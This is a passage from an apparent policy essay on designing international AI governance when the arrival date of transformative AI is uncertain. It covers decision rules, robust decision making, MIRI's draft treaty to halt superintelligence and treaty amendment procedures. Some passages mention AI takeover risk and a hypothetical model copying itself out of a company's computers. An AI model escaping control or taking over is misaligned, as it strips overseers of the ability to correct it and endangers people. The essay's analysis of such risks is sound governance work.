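|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict regime now | 35 | 40 | 35 | 2 of 3 |
| Light rules, fast revision | 23 | 60 | 30 | 3 of 3 |
| Wait | 38.5 | 90 | 60 | 1 of 3 |

According to the RAND book, Savage thought of minimax regret as a rule of thumb for people who are vague about the probabilities but certain that some strategy would keep even the largest loss acceptably small. People who think AI might kill everyone don't believe any available design meets this condition.

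### What depends on the invented numbers

Waiting is not the best choice under any of the four decision rules, and this conclusion is fairly secure. By expected loss, waiting beats light rules only if the chance of arrival in 2050 exceeds 86 to 89%, depending on how the remaining probability is divided between 2028 and 2035. But the conclusion depends on the assumption that, if AI arrives late, the loss from light rules is only 5 points greater than the loss from waiting. If early rules did lasting damage, such as by entrenching the largest companies, that gap would be wider and the case for waiting stronger.

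The choice between the strict regime and light rules is much less secure. Under minimax regret, light rules win because their largest regret is 30, compared with 35 for the strict regime. If their loss in 2028 were 66 instead of 60, their largest regret would be 36 and the strict regime would win. The same change would raise the expected loss of light rules only from 23 to 24.2, leaving them far ahead under the probabilities above.

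Expected loss does depend on the probabilities. If the chance of arrival in 2035 stays at 30%, the strict regime beats light rules once the chance of arrival in 2028 exceeds 40%. More generally, the strict regime wins when *p*(2028) > 0.5 − *p*(2035)/3. Light rules have the lower expected loss under both Kokotajlo's and Ord's timelines, though only narrowly under Kokotajlo's. He gives 28% for the current US presidential term, 48% for the next two and 24% for everything later. If these stand for arrival in 2028, 2035 and 2050, the expected loss is 32.4 for the strict regime and 28.8 for light rules. But some of the 48% falls in 2029 and 2030, which are closer to 2028 than to 2035, and moving just over nine percentage points from 2035 to 2028 would make the strict regime better. Ord's timeline is broader, with about 10% for 2028 and 40% for 2035, and gives an expected loss of 35 for the strict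 regime and 19 for light rules.

The result of robust satisficing depends on how governments set the tolerance. If they set it on the loss itself and accept any loss up to 40, the strict regime passes in all three futures and light rules pass in only two. A limit of 20 reverses the ranking, because the strict regime then fails in all three. A government that wants a particular design can therefore get it by arguing for a benchmark that favors it.

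The strict regime's good result in 2028 also depends on governments having it working by then, which the history of treaties makes doubtful. Suppose the odds of this are even, and that failure would leave the world as exposed as waiting would. The strict regime's expected loss in 2028 would then be 60 instead of 30, the same as for light rules. Since it would do worse than light rules in the other two futures, no probabilities would make it the better choice. Light rules would need to be ready in time too, but governments have usually agreed on reporting duties faster than on inspections.

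Minimax regret has a stranger weakness: the choice between two designs can depend on a third option that nobody would take. Suppose a delegation proposes a complete moratorium on advanced AI, with losses of 20, 70 and 80. Every rule above rejects it. But the moratorium lowers the smallest possible loss for 2028, against which regret for that year is measured, so the largest regret of light rules rises from 30 to 40. The strict regime's largest regret stays at 35, so minimax regret now recommends the strict regime. In a negotiation, a party that favors the strict regime could propose the moratorium just to get this result.

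The RAND book lists other faults that Savage himself described in this family of rules. The rules can be too sensitive to unlikely, high-consequence events, and they often fail to give a clear ranking. Participants can manipulate the result by lying about the weight they give to different futures. Savage also considered the rules undemocratic, because a view counts the same however many people hold it. This objection is weaker for treaties than for a single country's decisions, since most treaties already let a government stay out whatever the majority thinks.

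### Robust Decision Making

Three dates and three designs fit in a table, but a real choice between institutions involves many more uncertainties. Robust Decision Making (RDM) is a method for finding robust strategies when there are thousands of possible futures. In *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, Lempert (2019) describes it as using computers to improve decisions rather than predictions. The philosopher David Thorstad gives a simple example in *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science. Planners designing a flood wall can test several wall heights against a range of modelled water levels, without first deciding how high the water will probably rise.

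*Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes how the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water supplier in southern California, used the method. The agency's 2005 long-range plan relied on more groundwater and much more recycled water but did not consider climate change. In 2007, RAND helped the agency revisit the plan.

The people affected by a decision first agree on a list of their goals, the things they don't know and the policies they might adopt. In California, the goal was to avoid costs more than a fifth above the original estimate. The unknowns included rainfall, the price of imported water and whether the agency would meet its recycling targets.

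Analysts then run a computer model many times, each time testing one policy under one set of assumptions and recording how it performs. They tested the agency's 2005 plan in 200 such cases, extending to 2030, and it missed the cost goal in about 120.

The next step is to find what the failures have in common. Six quantities varied between the cases, but only a combination of three caused high costs: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least 3% less of it soaking into the ground, and a larger effect of climate change on imports than the agency expected. If any one of these was missing, the plan did reasonably well.

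Finally, the planners revise the policy to address its weakness, run the model again and decide whether the improvement is worth the trouble. One revision kept the same immediate measures but added a check every five years on whether the gap between supply and demand had grown past a set size. This cut the number of failures from 120 to about 30. Adding more recycling and more storage of surplus water cut failures to 25, and the agency chose this version. A package with every available improvement would have removed almost all the failures, but it was the hardest to carry out.

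This example suits the method unusually well because the agency had a single management and a clear measure of failure, and because a water shortage usually develops slowly enough to detect with a check every five years.

The same summary describes a case closer to politics. In 2007 the US Congress was deciding whether to renew a federal guarantee for insurers against very large terrorist attacks. RAND varied 17 assumptions over thousands of runs to see whether the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. The two that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses and the share of uninsured losses a future Congress would pay for. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office could not predict what a future Congress would do, so they assumed it would pay nothing, and found that the guarantee would be expensive. Lempert and colleagues found that the guarantee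 saved money at almost any other level of compensation, and Congress renewed it.

Analysts of an AI treaty would face the same temptation to set an unknown political reaction to zero. They could vary the arrival date, the speed of takeoff, how long the inspectorate takes to set up, how many states join and how often inspectors detect cheating. They might find that a proposed inspectorate fails only when transformative AI arrives early and a country outside the treaty is developing it secretly. The drafters would then know where to look for improvements. This extends robust decision making well beyond its usual setting, because no single authority would commission the analysis or be bound to act on it.

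Disagreement about the model is a larger difficulty. RAND's 2003 book describes the dispute over World3, the simulation behind the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. Economists pointed out that World3 had no prices, which in reality push people to use less of a scarce resource. Other critics thought it too pessimistic about technical progress and human foresight. Each group could reach a different conclusion by changing the model's structure, and nobody can check a model of the distant future against data in time to settle such a dispute.

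Lempert, Popper and Bankes reply that RDM needs a model only to generate a varied set of futures, not to predict the future. They would rather include some impossible futures than omit an important one, because analysts can discard an implausible case later. Generating many futures helps with unknown quantities, and to some extent with unknown relationships if analysts build several versions of the model. But hydrologists understand roughly how rain becomes groundwater. A model of an AI treaty would have to describe how governments react to an alarming new system, or whether strict inspections lead developers to hide their work, and there is very little evidence on either.

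### What has been done with RDM for AI

Researchers have mostly recommended RDM for AI governance rather than used it. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part online series, introduces such simulation methods to AI governance researchers and argues that these methods can help find policies that serve several goals at once. Earlier formal work on AI governance has mainly used game theory and standard economic models. No published study appears to have used RDM to simulate an international AI institution.

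*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) makes the fullest recent case for the approach. In frontier AI safety policies, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind state which dangerous capabilities they will test for and what safeguards they will then apply. Mengesha argues that these policies concentrate on preventing harm and contain little about how companies and governments would act together if prevention failed. The policies also treat each type of hazard separately, so some events might fit none of the categories, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's computers but fails to improve itself further, or a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety systems.

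The paper attributes the gap to incentives. A company that slows down or pays for spare emergency capacity bears the cost, while the benefits go to everyone, so companies do too little. Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which participants together had to contribute enough money to avert a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was needed, cooperation collapsed, even among people who understood the stakes and wanted it to succeed, because each expected less from the others.

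Mengesha's remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of crisis scenarios written by an independent panel. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what evidence would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and run exercises. Participants with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

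The registry follows the logic of RDM, since participants could file plans for a crisis without agreeing on how likely it was. Mengesha does not simulate the registry or existing policies, but claims that an imperfect mechanism set up soon is better than a perfect one set up later. The main support for this claim is the experience of the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report disease outbreaks. Analysts could use RDM to test the claim by looking for futures in which the early version does worse, for instance because participants trust plans that nobody has the means to carry out. Mengesha mentions this danger, and also that participants might file plans only for show and that the panel might be captured by the companies or agencies it is meant to challenge.

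Mengesha also considers a global system unrealistic while governments mistrust one another and hide what their AI can do. The paper suggests starting with national registries, agreements between pairs of countries such as the United States and Britain, or groups of companies, with procedures compatible enough to connect later.

Sarma and colleagues reach a similar recommendation without a formal method. They advise governments to favour measures that are useful on any timeline, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking of capabilities and forums for international coordination. They call these measures robust across scenarios but concede that many of the preparations they describe would come too late on the shortest credible timelines. A simulation would record those timelines as failures, and planners would then have to say whether they accept the failures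 or want quicker preparations.

### Whether the uncertainty is deep at all

Robust decision making (RDM) is designed for deep uncertainty, in which decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, how actions lead to outcomes, or how much the outcomes matter. People disagree about whether AI timelines fit this definition.

One side would combine the experts' views and minimise expected loss. If expert *i* gives future *f* the probability *pᵢ*(*f*), the combined probability is the weighted average Σ *wᵢpᵢ*(*f*), with weights summing to one. Ord's broad distribution rests on a similar idea. Others hope to calculate the probabilities from their components. A reader commenting on the online essay *Rebooting AI Governance* points to MTAIR, a project intended to turn a map of hypotheses about AI risk into a model that estimates the chance of transformative AI arriving by a given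 date.

There is a good argument for using probabilities even when they are disputed. Maximin and minimax regret treat a future with a 1% chance the same as one with a 50% chance, so they ignore whatever forecasters have learned about the odds. A government that declines to name a probability still acts as if it held some view of the odds. If the chance of arrival in 2035 is 30%, a government that chooses the strict regime is acting as if the chance of arrival in 2028 were above 40%, whether or not it would defend that figure. Even the RAND book accepts that standard decision analysis is the only logically consistent way to decide when its assumptions hold.

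The book argues that the assumptions don't hold for long-term policy. Experts regularly underestimate how likely they are to be surprised, and questioning them more carefully doesn't fix this. Parties to a dispute also know which probabilities support the policies they prefer, and choose those. The book's example is climate policy, but the problem would probably be worse in arms-control talks, where a government might exaggerate or play down its timeline to get better terms. AI forecasts also use different thresholds, so an average of Kokotajlo's forecast and that of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, for example, doesn't describe any single event.

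How much this matters depends on the choice. Suppose one government gives the three dates in the table probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and another gives them 5%, 5% and 90%. The first government prefers the strict regime, with an expected loss of 32 against 38 for light rules. The second narrowly prefers waiting, with an expected loss of 12 against 13 for light rules. If they average their probabilities equally, light rules are best, with an expected loss of 25.5. Light rules remain best as long as the first government's probabilities get between about 4% and 81% of the weight, so the two governments do not need to agree on exact weights.

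Averaging doesn't help when governments value the outcomes differently. Sarma and colleagues note that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may reasonably make different choices, because they might weigh security against innovation differently. The differences between states can be much larger. Suppose a country puts the losses from the strict regime at 60, 60 and 80, twice those in the table, because its companies lead in AI. It would do at least as well with light rules whatever the arrival date, so no forecast would give it a reason to choose the strict regime.

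Some governments may not want a robust strategy. According to the RAND book, leaders who believe their nation has been wronged may regard a missed chance to overturn the established order as the real failure. They would judge a strategy by the few futures in which they could gain a great deal. A government that sees advanced AI as its one chance to overtake a rival might reason this way and so see little value in a treaty that protects everyone against the worst outcomes.

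The case for using probabilities is therefore stronger for arrival dates than for the rest of the table. Forecasts of the date are poor, but they contain some information, and averaging them is better than assuming we know nothing. Nobody has comparable forecasts of how much harm a given treaty would prevent if transformative AI arrived in 2028, and states have no common scale for weighing that harm against lost growth or lost power. Those questions would remain deeply uncertain even if everyone accepted the same timeline.

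RDM can still narrow such a dispute. Lempert and colleagues suggest that analysts ask what people would have to believe in order to reject one option and choose another. Two governments that accept the losses in the table and both put the chance of arrival in 2035 at 30% would have to put the chance of arrival in 2028 above 40% to reject light rules. If one says 10% and the other 35%, both can accept light rules despite their wide disagreement. If the second says 45%, they at least know to focus their debate on evidence about the next two years.

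## Designing for early arrival and the worst case

Because international institutions take a long time to build, many people want them designed mainly for early arrival, even if they think a later date is more likely. Their argument has four premises: early arrival is plausible, the world would be least prepared for it, some of the harm would be permanent, and the world would lose little by preparing if AI arrives late.

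Preparing is worthwhile on average if *p* × *r* × *H* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of early arrival, *r* is the chance that the preparations are ready and work, and *H* is the harm they would then prevent. *C* is their cost, minus the value of any use they have if AI arrives late. Ord puts *p* at about 20% for the next five years. If *r* is 50%, *H* must be more than ten times *C*. A laboratory that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities probably meets this condition if the risk of catastrophe is real. A worldwide ban on large AI projects costs far more, so the case for it depends much more on *H*, which nobody can measure.

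### Testing the premises

Early arrival is plausible. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted that "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030, as Ord recounts in his Forethought essay. Sarma and colleagues compare early AGI to a war over Taiwan or an attack like that of 11 September 2001, which deserve full planning even if they are unlikely. But a government can't decide how much to spend on preparing for early arrival just from knowing that it is plausible.

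It is less certain that the world would be least prepared for early arrival. Early arrival would leave less time to train inspectors and research how to control AI, but inspectors would also have fewer chips and skilled people to track.

Whether the harm would be permanent depends on what goes wrong. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) says that humanity could probably survive wars, cyberattacks and engineered pandemics that AI made possible, but that an AI takeover would be worse because nobody could reverse it. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform people at every task. A takeover would be as permanent in 2045 as in 2028, so permanence is a reason to prepare for the worst case at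 any date, but not to give early dates extra weight.

The cost of preparing is the most disputed premise, and Sarma and colleagues present both sides. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments haven't prepared, companies might deploy dangerous systems without safeguards, and regulators would have to improvise. If it arrives in 2050, a country that began preparing in the 2020s would only have paid early for technical staff, evaluation and monitoring that it would want anyway.

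However, preparing for early arrival uses money that governments could spend on present problems. Badly designed early rules can favour large companies that can afford to comply, hinder open-source developers, and keep defenders from using current AI tools. They can also discourage research, and nobody can measure how many inventions are lost as a result. These harms are diffuse and slow to appear, so governments can easily underrate them compared with a vivid catastrophe. The argument for planning around the worst case also sets no clear limit on precautions, since a small chance of an enormous loss can justify almost any of them.

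The case for preparing early concerns skills and equipment that governments would build up, while much of the case against concerns restrictions they would impose. Preparing early does little harm if AI arrives late, provided that it means building capacity. Sarma and colleagues favour measures that are useful on any timeline, but they think security policy should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because an unexpected dangerous capability would do far more harm than building evaluation infrastructure too soon. They also recommend coordinating evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research internationally, for instance through the G7. Their reasoning supports an agreement to share test results much better than it supports a ban.

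### Hedging and betting

In the Forethought essay, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by devoting somewhat more effort to it than its probability alone would justify. For example, a government that sees a 20% chance of arrival within five years might devote 35% of its preparations to that possibility. If it devoted 90%, it would be betting on early arrival and would be poorly prepared if transformative AI arrived in 2040.

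Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge more. He thinks professionals who already work on the risks of AI are hedging strongly, and he suspects they may have begun to bet on very short timelines, since he sees many more appeals for work aimed at those than at long ones. He isn't sure, because he can't easily see all of their work. Acting soon also makes sense even if transformative AI arrives late, because few people work on AI safety and governance now, so an extra person's work probably achieves more today than it would later.

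Ord's advice is about portfolios of projects, so it needs some adjustment for agreements between states. A country can't be divided by percentage among inspection regimes, but governments can prepare several agreements and adopt only the one they need. Scher and colleagues list measures that governments could begin today, including locating AI chips, testing verification with satellite data, and setting up AI hotlines between Washington and Beijing. These measures are a small burden compared with halting AI development, and most would also be useful for a different agreement.

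### Why the worst case may come late

Early arrival and the worst case are different, though people often treat them as the same. Transformative AI could arrive in 2028 through a gradual takeoff, in a few companies that governments can supervise, or in 2045, at a time when dozens of groups can build it and the great powers are close to war.

Ord expects something bad if transformative AI arrives within two years. In the Forethought essay, he guesses that a company would recklessly let AI improve itself, much as in *AI 2027*. By 2035, however, several conditions that now make an agreement feasible might be gone. Ord thinks China could have a strong chip industry by then, which would give inspectors a second supply chain to monitor. If there had been a war over Taiwan, cooperation with China would be very difficult.

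Training a dangerous system would probably also take much less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued from 2028 to 2035, the same ability would need about one two-thousandth of the computation (3⁷ = 2,187). An agreement that relied on finding large data centres might then miss dangerous projects, because they could run in smaller ones.

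Late arrival would have advantages too. Engineers might by then have built secure monitoring devices into chips. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that these devices would take two to five years to develop. Ord notes that by 2035 unemployment might be above 10% and the public might feel strongly about AI, so voters might accept rules that seem impossible now. It is hard to say whether these advantages would outweigh the spread of chips and the loss of trust.

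An institution designed for early arrival has to be quick, and it can rely on today's small number of chip suppliers. One designed for a severe late arrival has to last for decades and cover countries and technologies that are not important yet. Even a government that used maximin, which ranks designs by their largest possible loss, would first have to decide whether its worst case was an early or a late arrival.

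### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

The most detailed design for the severe case is a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. It rests on the belief, stated in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. An earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A conference version by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) came out in July without the draft articles. It still concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

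The draft concerns superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. This is a higher threshold than transformative AI. Since nobody could safely test for that capability, the parties would treat any unauthorised training above set limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. They intend to stop well before the threshold, while AI still can't automate AI research.

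**Limits on training.** Scher and colleagues propose limiting the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI system. They would rather limit what the system can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved methods only |
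| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³, for further training of models older than the agreement | Banned |

Companies have already trained models at a scale the ban would cover. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴ operations in training, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, and a technical body could exempt safe activities, such as medical AI or self-driving cars.

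**Chips.** Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Sixteen H100s would also need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, which makes a banned training run on an unmonitored cluster impractical. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards. Taiwan, which makes most advanced AI chips, could accept inspections without joining the agreement, as it already does for nuclear facilities.

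**Verification.** Inspectors would have to determine whether chips were training a model or running an existing one. They could install cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also connect chips with slow cables, which are adequate for running a model but not for training a large one. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

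The agreement would also restrict research, because better algorithms would undermine the limits. At the rate of improvement above, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would need only 10²² after a little over four years, and its developer would no longer have to report it. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer alone saved as much computation as about two years of ordinary progress. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient general-purpose training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they work, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They are less confident that officials could find a small group working on a different kind of AI with ordinary computers.

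Inspectors could also demand access to a suspicious site within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. However, the Executive Council must approve each of these inspections by consensus, and at first its only members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly compensates by relying on each country's intelligence services, but they would be weakest inside a rival's military facilities, where a secret project would probably be.

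Countries would normally begin enforcing the agreement with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb facilities used to develop superintelligence, including those of countries outside the agreement. The other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. A country that never joined would have made no such promise, so attacking it could start the kind of war that an AI agreement is partly meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 as a precedent. They accept that precedents show only that governments are willing to take such steps, not that the steps work.

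**Exit.** A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. It could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence. North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how little such conditions can achieve against a determined government. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

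The agreement has no end date. The halt might end once researchers have been solving alignment problems for years and agree on which methods work. There is no measurable test for this, so lifting the halt would depend on the United States and China agreeing that it was safe.

The draft is designed for the worst case, but it may not be ready in time if transformative AI arrives early. Scher and colleagues describe a possible route that starts with joint declarations and information sharing, then moves to pilot verification, and finally to binding limits. They don't say how long this would take. If it took about eight years, as the IAEA's first inspection did, the binding limits would come too late for any arrival before 2035.

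The design also depends on AI not advancing much before the agreement takes effect. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that running existing models did not obviously speed up the development of superintelligence by much. Kokotajlo has since estimated that AI roughly doubles the speed of software engineers at AI companies. If he is right, inspectors may need to monitor how people use existing models, which Scher and colleagues consider harder and perhaps impossible.

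### The cost if superintelligence is decades away

Scher and colleagues name the main drawbacks of their plan but do not estimate their size. The world would go without more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, technology companies and their investors would lose money, and inspections might expose secrets.

If superintelligence could not arrive before 2050 anyway, a halt that began in 2027 would impose these costs for 23 years before it prevented anything. If the halt lowered world economic growth by half a percentage point a year, for example, world output in 2050 would be about 11% lower than without it. The true loss might be much smaller, because people could keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, or larger if general AI would have sped up science.

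Scher and colleagues give two reasons not to wait. Nobody can tell in advance when AI will become dangerous, so a government that waits might act too late. Waiting would also allow chips to spread and secret facilities to appear, so a halt in 2045 might not be enforceable. The second reason is stronger for people who expect transformative AI to arrive late, but it mainly supports tracking chips now. It supports an immediate ban on training only if governments could not sustain the tracking without a ban.

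Destroying existing chips and the factories that make them might leave a country needing a decade or more to build superintelligence, which would give others plenty of time to intervene. But the draft lets chips remain in use because Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible and didn't want to lose the benefits of current AI.

### Calls for a ban in 2026

The idea of a ban predates MIRI's draft. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

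In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who heads the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and negotiate an international ban. He thinks monitoring is possible because Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs, and satellites can see large data centres. He worries that within a few years the resources needed to build superintelligence could become too small to monitor. Miotti proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against violators, and does not mention the military strikes that MIRI's draft allows. He also does not propose specific training limits or conditions for ending the ban.

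Miotti answers doubts about cooperation by noting that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This is weak evidence that a ban on building a technology would work because, as Scher and colleagues note, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If a single superintelligence could kill everyone, an AI ban would have to prevent development much more reliably than that treaty has.

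In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, Des Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, argues that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control, so in principle all governments should be able to agree on a prohibition. This holds only if governments believe that nobody could control it. A government that expected to control superintelligence, or thought its rival might, could see a great advantage in building it first. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt.

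### Objections and replies

One objection is that rules written early will stop working as the technology changes. The draft's limits, for example, assume that capable AI needs large numbers of specialised chips. In his Forethought essay, Ord advises people who take late arrival seriously to be less enthusiastic about plans tailored to the present. Scher and colleagues reply that the head of the technical body could change the training limits immediately in an emergency. But the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. The reply is convincing if the United States and China continue to agree on the danger, and much less so if they fall out.

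Lost credibility is a particular problem for an agreement that works. Suppose governments justify a halt by saying that superintelligence will otherwise arrive by 2029. If it hasn't arrived by 2032, supporters will say that the halt worked, critics will say that the danger was never real, and the public will have no easy way to tell who is right. Ord advises against claims that would discredit people's position if AI arrives late. Governments could follow this advice by giving a range of dates or by basing the agreement on AI capabilities. MIRI's draft mostly avoids the problem because it gives no year for the arrival of superintelligence.

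A halt could also concentrate power, because two governments would control the rules for everyone and officials would monitor researchers and computing facilities. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous, because control over an aligned superintelligence might rest with one to ten people. The strength of this reply depends on when superintelligence arrives. Some monitoring may be worth accepting to avoid such a concentration if superintelligence is close. But if it is decades away, the agreement would create surveillance powers long before the danger they are supposed to prevent, and governments might use them for other purposes.

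Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the emphasis on restricting access in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society gradually, as earlier general technologies did. They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few organisations can make society less resilient, because many services would depend on the same few models and share their weaknesses. The policy could also fail if someone leaked a model. They would rather strengthen the systems that attackers target, for instance by finding and fixing software flaws. Sarma and colleagues cite them for the related point that practical obstacles to using a new capability partly determine how it affects the balance between attackers and defenders.

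Scher and colleagues support better defences but don't think they will be enough. Biological weapons may be much cheaper to make than to defend against. Even where defence eventually wins, as it might in cybersecurity, attackers could have the advantage for a time before defenders secure every important system. Superintelligence might also invent weapons that nobody has thought to prepare for.

These arguments partly concern different dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is strong where the danger is people misusing AI and defenders can use similar tools. Their remedy would help much less against an AI system that was far more capable than the defenders and acting against them, but they doubt such a system is realistic. A government that can't decide between the two views has good reason to pay for stronger defences now, since both sides want them and they would be useful whenever transformative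 AI arrives. A halt on training is much harder to justify on both views, because it would also deny defenders better tools.

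## Institutions built to be revised

In the earlier example with three designs, light rules did well on the assumption that an international body could tighten them quickly. Ordinary treaty law makes this difficult, because an amendment is in effect a new treaty that binds only the states that ratify it. Drafters who expect to be wrong about the arrival date can write faster amendment procedures into the original text, and existing treaties contain several they could copy.

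### How treaties change

In a framework convention, governments agree on aims, regular meetings and reporting, and leave binding limits to later protocols. Each protocol is a separate treaty that members of the framework can decline to join. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer worked this way, and the Montreal Protocol soon followed. Climate negotiators took longer, adopting a framework in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which took effect only in 2005. Thompson, in *Rational Design in Motion*, calls flexibility the climate regime's most important feature, but a framework's flexibility is limited because governments have to ratify every new protocol.

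The Montreal Protocol avoids this for one kind of change. Its parties can "adjust" how much of a listed chemical countries may produce or consume, and by when. According to the text published by Japan's trade ministry, METI, the protocol's secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting can decide. Originally, that majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest users could block a change. A 1990 amendment agreed in London, reproduced by the UN's environment programme, UNEP, replaced this condition with separate majorities of developing countries and of all other parties.

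Adjustments bind all parties, including any that voted against them. They normally take effect six months after governments receive formal notice, under the clause quoted in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*. The parties adopted their first adjustments on 29 June 1990, and these took effect on 7 March 1991, just over eight months later, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) shows that adjustments adopted in December 1995 took almost exactly as long. One of them cut a figure in the cap on HCFCs, a family of substitute chemicals, from 3.1 to 2.8%. But parties can adjust only the controls on chemicals that the protocol already lists. They needed the London amendment to add new chemicals in 1990, and it entered into force in August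 1992 and bound only the countries that ratified it.

At the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, governments can accept a treaty amendment by staying silent. IMO's *Conventions* traces this rule to problems with the 1960 convention on safety at sea. Governments adopted six sets of amendments to it between 1966 and 1973, but none received enough acceptances to take effect. In 1974 they put the changes into a new convention and made silence count as acceptance for most of its technical annexes. An amendment to those annexes now takes effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The waiting period is two years, which the agency's Maritime Safety Committee can shorten to one. Amendments generally enter into force within 18 to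 24 months.

This procedure, called tacit acceptance, doesn't apply to the agency's own charter, which changes only after two-thirds of the members formally accept an amendment. Members adopted an amendment in November 1991 to give a committee permanent status, and it took effect in December 2008 (IMO, 1991). Another took nine years, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to the Convention on the International Maritime Organization* (1993).

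Drafters can also put technical detail into annexes and let specialists lead the revisions. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have a simplified procedure for such changes, which starts with a technical evaluation by the OPCW's staff. They used it in November 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents to the convention's list of controlled chemicals, and the change took effect in June 2020. This was fast for a treaty, but still two years and three months after the Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

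The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to decide by majority whether to extend it permanently or for further fixed periods. *Networked Nonproliferation* describes strong opposition to an unlimited term during the original negotiations, including from West Germany. In 1995 the members made the treaty permanent, a major foreign policy goal of the Clinton administration according to American Affairs. In doing so, the states without nuclear weapons gave up the leverage that the approaching expiry date had given them.

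NPT members kept the review conferences, which take place every five years. They also hold preparatory meetings in three of the years between, so they meet formally in four years out of five, which keeps officials' attention on the treaty. Members without nuclear weapons have mostly used the conferences to complain about slow disarmament. A review conference can't change the treaty's text, and by custom it works by consensus. The conferences of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all failed. The German institute SWP still judges the treaty resilient in *The NPT Is Dead, Long Live the NPT!* (2026), noting that it has 191 parties and that states have largely upheld its central norm.

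Finally, a withdrawal clause lets a single state change its own obligations by leaving. An NPT member can leave after three months' notice if it explains which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Ford, a former member of the US National Security Council staff, notes that several governments, including Iran's, have recently threatened to leave. Völkerrechtsblog's *Wind of (Nuclear) Change* (2026) argues that Germany could lawfully withdraw in certain circumstances, and could trade that right for firmer security guarantees. The right to leave can therefore help a government renegotiate even if it never leaves.

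### Which uncertainties favour flexibility

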